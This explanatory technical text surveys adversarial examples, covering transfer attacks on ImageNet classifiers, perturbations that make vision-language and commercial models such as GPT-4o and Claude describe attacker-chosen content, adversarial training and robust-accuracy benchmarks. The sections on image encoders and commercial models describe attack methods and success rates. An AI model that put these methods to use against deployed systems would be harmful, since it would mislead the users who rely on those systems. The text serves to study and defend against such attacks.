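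Transfer took much larger changes than a white-box attack. The perturbations made on one network averaged about 23 brightness levels, more than ten times what was enough to fool that network itself. Attacking four networks together took about 17 levels for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones. These are all far above the customary ImageNet budget of 4 levels, so the high transfer rates don't apply to barely visible changes. At the same average size, FGSM examples transferred less well than examples that followed the gradient itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that some types of attack transfer better than others on ImageNet.

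Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities close to 0. They concluded that the explanation based on similar weights doesn't hold for ImageNet. However, two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003. A similarity several times larger would still look close to 0, but its effect, added up over so many pixels, could shift the target's score considerably.

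They explain this by the boundaries between classes. For one photograph of an anemone fish, they drew a plane through the space of images, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The correctly labelled region had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of the region for one network usually did so for the others. But no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so a target label chosen in advance is unlikely to lie along any one gradient. A digit classifier has only nine wrong labels, so a transferred error is far more likely to match the chosen one by chance.

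To test a commercial system, the researchers sent altered photographs to Clarifai, whose image classifier used unknown training data and a different set of labels. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% produced labels unrelated to the true object, and 2% produced labels close to the target. For examples made on four networks together, the rates were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether two labels were close, but the pattern matches their other tests.

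### Image encoders and the models built on them

Many current models take in both images and text. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a language model uses to write a caption or answer a question. CLIP, a common family of encoders, was trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can target such a model without a class label by using a loss that measures how far the altered picture's embedding has moved from the original's, or how close it has come to another picture's. The gradient steps and the budget work as before.

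Large image models often share a ready-made encoder, which lets adversarial examples transfer between them in a way that hardly exists among digit classifiers, since people usually train those from scratch. The models tested in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) include LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and a version of BLIP-2, which all use the same CLIP encoder from OpenAI. An attacker who has that encoder's weights has part of all three models, whatever language model each one uses.

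*VEAttack* (2025), which attacks models through their encoders, uses budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 when the attacker has the exact encoder. It allows larger budgets for transfer attacks, with 8/255 between versions of CLIP and 16/255 between CLIP and other kinds of encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in its white-box tests of captions and answers. At 8/255, LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder "almost completely fails", according to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026).

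An attack can also concentrate its changes in a small part of the picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches (about 1.2%) into which a captioning model divides an image. The same alteration can be applied to any picture, and 94–96% of the time it produced the caption Parekh had chosen. This attack is closer to the few-pixel attacks on digits than to an L∞ attack.

Targeted attacks now transfer much better than they did in 2016. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) compares versions of a transferred attack on three open image-and-text models. The simplest version fooled LLaVA on 67.7% of images but produced the target on only 27.6%, a gap like the one Liu and colleagues found. With all its components, the attack fooled LLaVA on 99.6% of images and produced the target on 96.4%.

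### Commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another, the target. They used three versions of CLIP together to create the altered pictures, then tested them on models whose weights they didn't have. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption for the altered picture was similar enough to its caption for the target. The table gives success rates on 100 images.

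| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Most attacks failed at 4/255, the customary ImageNet budget, but nearly all of them worked on GPT-4o at 16/255. People in Sen and colleagues' study noticed an FGSM pattern at about 4 levels, so a person comparing the original and altered pictures would probably notice changes of 16 levels.

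Two other results agree with the ImageNet work. Using a single substitute lowered the success rate by 40%. The version of the attack that best matched the target picture's embedding on the substitutes transferred worst, probably because it had adapted too closely to them. Reasoning models were no harder to fool. At 16/255, the attack's success rate was 94% on o1 and 35% on Claude 3.7 in thinking mode. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason only in text, after the same kind of image processing.

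*DarkLLM* (2026) reports that this attack, using one substitute, succeeded on 65% of images for GPT-4o, 34% for GPT-5-mini, 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Gemini 3 Flash. These newer models appear somewhat harder to fool but still vulnerable. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) also reports that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are not very robust to images made on ALBEF, an open image-and-text model.

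In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the attack and tested it on the newest models.

| Model | 2025 attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

The improvement comes mainly from less noisy gradients. Many encoders cut an image into fixed patches, so shifting the view by a few pixels changes the gradient almost completely. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the gradients from several views, the part that all the views shared added up and the rest mostly cancelled out.

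The older attack had done much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude in 2025, but on these newer models the order is reversed. A low success rate on one version of a commercial model is therefore weak evidence about the next version, which may use a different encoder. The rate may also rise when someone improves the attack.

### Why a wrong caption differs from a wrong label

A digit has only one correct label out of ten, whereas a photograph can be captioned correctly in many ways. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog on a beach to make a model describe a child eating cake. The model might answer "a puppy on sand", "a cat by the sea", "a blurry abstract scene" or "a child at a table". The first answer is right and the others are wrong to different degrees, but only the last resembles the target. All three wrong answers would count as successes under the untargeted error rate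 used for digits, but at most the last would count in a targeted caption test.

Vague answers are common. Li and colleagues examined the failed attempts of three earlier attacks. GPT-4o gave descriptions such as "blurry" for 6% to 21% of these images, and Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% to 76%. The success rate doesn't count these answers, even though the model no longer described the picture properly.

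The definition of success can change the result more than the choice of model does. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the two captions' similarity above 0.3, and 95% of attacks on GPT-4o at 16/255 met that threshold. They also listed several keywords for each target picture by hand and checked how many appeared in the caption. On the same images, 82% of captions contained at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% contained at least half, and 13% contained all of them. The 95% success rate therefore means that GPT-4o usually mentioned something from the target picture, though it seldom described the whole scene.

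*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, but it uses a different rule for success. An attack succeeds if CLIP's similarity score for the picture and the caption falls below a cut-off, and the reported rate is an average over cut-offs from 0.20 to 0.40. The caption doesn't have to mention any target. This difference alone could explain why Claude 3.5 looks as vulnerable as GPT-4o here but much less vulnerable in Li and colleagues' test. CLIP also often gives correct captions a score of only about 0.3, so at the higher cut-offs even an unaltered photograph could count as a successful attack.

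Caption tests need a baseline from unaltered pictures. In digit tests, the baseline is the ordinary error rate, often below 1%. But a language model can describe the same picture differently each time, as *MAA* (2025) points out. That study compares each altered picture's description with several descriptions of the original, so that ordinary variation in wording affects all the attacks equally. Other studies, including *Robust-LLaVA*, score captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. A fall in the average CIDEr score doesn't show how many captions became wrong, because the same fall can come from many captions getting slightly worse or a few becoming nonsense.

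An image that changes a classifier's label may not change a caption in the same way. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* reused images made to fool a classifier, without adapting them to captioning. The attack was a visible logo on clothing, so its pixel changes didn't have to be small. The target object appeared in 30% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones, counting only captions that placed it in the scene as a real object. Captions that described a picture of the target printed on a shirt didn't count because they would be accurate, a distinction that a classifier can't make when it has to choose one label.

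## Robust training on ImageNet and beyond

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, after earlier work had tried it only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their network became almost immune to the attack used in training, but an attack that took five small gradient steps defeated it. Later ImageNet networks withstand many-step attacks on most photographs, though the perturbations allowed are only about a nineteenth the size of those usually allowed on MNIST.

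### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies about 78% of unaltered photographs correctly. They changed the method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on digits in three ways:

- In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and left the other 16 alone. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations according to the batch they are in, and training worked better when every batch contained both kinds of image.
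- They drew a new ε for each attacked image, between 0 and 16 brightness levels out of 255, with small values more likely. With a fixed ε, the network became robust only to that ε.
- They took one gradient step towards the label that the network considered least likely, instead of a step away from the correct label.

Training took about 150,000 updates on 50 machines, each with its own batch. That amounts to 240 million images, or 187 passes through the training set. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The iterative attack moves towards the least likely label in steps of one brightness level.

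| Attack | Budget (levels of 255) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step | 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| One step | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative | 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

At a budget of 4 levels, the iterative attack takes only five steps, yet it lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy almost to that of the ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues later saw the same failure in CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

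One experiment varied network size by scaling the number of filters in every layer from half to double, with several sizes in between. After adversarial training, larger networks kept a larger share of their accuracy under one-step attacks, approaching 100% at double size. The trend was similar under iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but no network came close to 100%.

On unmodified images, adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found that it lowered the error rate on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues think it acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that has memorised a small training set. But an ImageNet network still misclassifies many of its training images, and further regularisation can increase those errors.

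### How labels leak

Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely label because FGSM, which uses the correct one, gave absurd results. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 87.6% of photographs attacked with FGSM at 4 levels. They called this label leaking, the effect behind the similar CIFAR-10 results described earlier. It happens as follows:

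1. The attack takes a photograph labelled "goldfinch" and computes the gradient of the loss for that label.
2. FGSM moves every colour value up or down by ε, in a pattern that depends on the correct label.
3. The training program gives the network the altered photograph with the label "goldfinch". After many such examples, the network associates this kind of pattern with goldfinches, just as it associates yellow feathers with them.
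4. In the test, the attack again uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The pattern gives away the answer, even for some photographs that the network would otherwise get wrong.

Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked when the network classified an image correctly only if the attack had used the correct label. The leaking disappeared when they trained and tested with attacks based on the least likely label, and the network's accuracy was then 77.3% without an attack and 73.1% under an attack of 4 levels. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because many steps produce more varied patterns.

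For testing with FGSM, they recommend replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction. Training with that version helped little, giving 42.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4 levels, compared with 39.0% without adversarial training. Training with a random or least likely label gave about 75% accuracy.

Labels had leaked on MNIST too. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak until it appeared on ImageNet, because the attack on digits caused far more errors than the leak prevented. The clearest symptom, higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, is also harder to see on MNIST. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can gain at most one percentage point under attack, while Inception v3 could gain over 20.

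### Ensemble Adversarial Training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had noticed that iterative attacks transferred poorly between ImageNet networks, so they hoped their network would resist attackers who didn't have its weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed that it was more vulnerable to such attackers than hoped, because one-step training had masked its gradients.

With perturbations of up to 16/256, a white-box one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6% in this network, while one-step examples made on another network, Inception v4, caused 36.3%. Adding a small random step before the white-box gradient step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps caused only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the direction of the network's own gradient.

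A one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished.

Ensemble Adversarial Training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues had tried on digits, trains a network partly on adversarial examples made by attacking other networks. On ImageNet, they chose at random for each batch whether to attack the network being trained or one of two or three fixed networks. The table gives error rates at 16/256. Its last column gives the error rate under the most harmful of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

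| Network and training | No attack | One step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

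Ensemble training lowered the worst error rate on transferred adversarial examples by about 7 points compared with one-step training, and it partly repaired the gradients. But error rates stayed about as high as after one-step training under white-box attacks that used a random first step or several gradient steps.

The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence contest, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under the other competitors' attacks. The organisers had chosen easy photographs, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so attackers in the final round could use its weights.

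In the final results, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly changed each picture before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every attack submitted. More elaborate transfer attacks later reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained networks as well.

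### What PGD training costs

So far, resisting white-box attacks has required training on examples from many-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did on digits. With k attack steps, each image takes k + 1 gradient passes (one for each step and one for the weight update), compared with one in ordinary training.

Two papers on vision transformers keep this number low on ImageNet. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains with 2 PGD steps, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trains with 5. The last row of the table shows what the digit method would take.

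| Training | Attack steps | Passes per image | Training images | Passes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 40 | 41 | 60,000 | 2.5 million |
| ImageNet, 2 steps | 2 | 3 | 1.2 million | 3.6 million |
| ImageNet, 5 steps | 5 | 6 | 1.2 million | 7.2 million |
| ImageNet, 40 steps | 40 | 41 | 1.2 million | 49 million |

With 40 steps, one round through ImageNet would need twenty times as many passes as one through MNIST. Each pass would also handle 192 times as many input values, in a far larger network. Even with 5 steps, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* stopped training after 10 rounds to save time, which took as many passes as 60 rounds of ordinary training.

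Shorter attacks are workable with a smaller perturbation budget. With a budget of 4/255, five steps of 2/255 can move a colour value across its whole allowed range of 8/255. But a network trained on just two-step attacks might resist only those, so *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* tests with 40 steps.

Counting passes somewhat overstates the computation needed. An ordinary update has three parts that take roughly equal work: computing the scores, passing the slopes back through the layers, and computing a slope for every weight. An attack step doesn't need the third part, so ten attack steps and an update take about as much work as (10 × 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 7.7 ordinary updates. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for ten-step training on CIFAR-10 at 9 times that of ordinary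 training. Their loss also includes the unaltered image, which raises the estimate from 7.7 to 8.7.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the AutoAttack results from the RobustBench ranking in July 2026. The most robust networks were the following.

| Collection | Budget | Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
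| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Both networks come from MeanSparse, a method Amini and colleagues published in 2024 for modifying a network after training to make it more robust. The CIFAR-10 network is convolutional and, judging by the sizes of its smaller versions, has about 365 million weights. The ImageNet network, Swin-L, is a transformer with about 200 million. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking were trained on extra data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet networks was.

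RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024. It also lists only networks that somebody has submitted, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen quickly. When *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* appeared in 2022, the leading entry scored 38.14%, and the paper's own network reached about 41.8%. The top score has since risen by another 20 points. Both model size and training methods contributed. The 2022 paper raised ε gradually during training, altered the training images less and used stronger weight decay, which together added about 13 points of robust accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy.

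Robust networks still make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. The best robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, though the comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary one, CoCa, was trained on far more images. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, PGD training barely reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

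### Why the scores don't form a ranking

Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3. The best CIFAR-10 network kept 75.28% and the best ImageNet network kept 62.12%, but the three figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

The difference would be far larger at equal budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255 for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten PGD steps. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, even though 32/255 (0.125) is less than half the MNIST budget. The ImageNet network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* had almost no accuracy at 16/255.

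Using the same perturbation budget for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet wouldn't make their accuracies comparable. A budget of 0.3 is large enough to leave a photograph without a clear true class, while a robust MNIST network would lose hardly any accuracy at 4/255. Random guessing is also right 10% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

Even on one dataset, the choice of ε can change how networks rank. Scionis and colleagues therefore propose scoring each network over the whole range of ε. At every ε, they take the highest accuracy any of the compared networks reaches, then measure how far a given network's accuracy falls below it. The score doesn't depend on a single ε, but it does depend on which networks are compared, and scores on digits can't be compared with scores on photographs.

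### How far scale can go on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 networks were simply too small or short of data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, made by generative models that had learned to imitate CIFAR-10. Then they fitted a formula to the test loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they get. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones. The formula predicted results well on two sets of synthetic images that they had not used to fit it.

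According to the fit, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. Earlier researchers had made their networks too big. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous leading method's network, which had 267 million weights.

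Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples drawn largely from 300 million different synthetic images. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The benefit of the extra images is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take about a billion times more computation, an average of less than 2 points for every tenfold increase.

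The forecast extrapolates over nine powers of ten, so it can't be precise. It also assumes that researchers will keep using similar networks and training methods, but a better training recipe added 13 points on ImageNet. MeanSparse has since added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a network of the same design. The forecast is therefore good evidence that enlarging existing methods is an impractical way to close the gap, but much weaker evidence about the highest accuracy any method could reach.

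### People and attacked photographs

To see where the limit of 90% might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original versions of those images.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, almost exactly the projected limit. On the 2,629 images they did label, it was about 64%. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had created a recognisable object of another class. The others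 no longer showed any clear object.

In earlier examples, attacks mostly needed L∞ budgets above 8/255 to change the class people saw in a photograph. Here a budget of 8/255 was enough, probably because the attacked network was robust. Fooling a robust network often requires drawing something that looks like the wrong class, whereas an attack on an ordinary network can use faint patterns that people ignore.

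The agreement between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it seems. People's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered ones, so they misread about 11–15% of these photographs even without an attack. Those errors account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points they fell short, and the attack explains only the rest. The sample was also very small, with three labellers from the research team.

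The 90.46% figure is the accuracy a person would get on images perturbed to fool one particular network. It does not measure human robustness, because a perturbation designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. RobustBench, by contrast, tests each network with attacks made for that network.

Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. But Bartoldson and colleagues only checked images that the network got wrong. People may also see a different class in some of the 7,371 images that the network got right, as they did with many digits at ε = 0.3.

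On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the robust digit network already scores higher than a classifier that always agreed with people probably could. On CIFAR-10, the best network is about 15 points below the estimated human score, so it still makes many mistakes that people don't.

Higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably make ImageNet networks categorize images more like people either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the top ImageNet networks on RobustBench with human judgements of 1,008 test images. The networks agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, though the human answers were consistent enough to allow 86% to 88% agreement. Networks that better withstood a 100-step PGD attack did not agree with people more often.

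### Very large datasets and image encoders

Companies already train image models on hundreds of times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, usually without adversarial training. The extra data alone appears to improve robustness too little to replace training with PGD. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, reports that ten times as much training data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. At the reported rate for data, going from a million images to a billion would lower the success rate by only about 10%.

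The choice of training images can matter more than their number. DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, did better than some models trained on much larger but less selective ones. The study's tests include random changes and shifts in artistic style, which are much easier to withstand than PGD, so its results don't measure white-box robustness and probably make the models look more robust than they are. Fine-tuning ResNet50 networks on adversarial examples made them more robust to changes in an image's structure but not in its colours.

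An image encoder such as CLIP can also go through adversarial training, even though it has no class labels to defend. One way is to keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and train a second copy, E, with the aim

minimise over E's weights the average, over images x, of [ the maximum over allowed δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² ].

The attack alters a picture to move its embedding as far as possible from the original embedding, and training moves it back toward the original. Since the robust encoder's embeddings stay close to the original encoder's, a language model built on the original encoder can use the robust one without retraining. One robust encoder could therefore protect every model that uses the original.

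Defending an image encoder is harder than defending a digit classifier, because the encoder has to preserve whatever a caption might mention, including colours, textures and small background objects. These are the details that a small perturbation can most easily change. A digit classifier only has to keep one of ten answers stable, so it can discard shades of grey.
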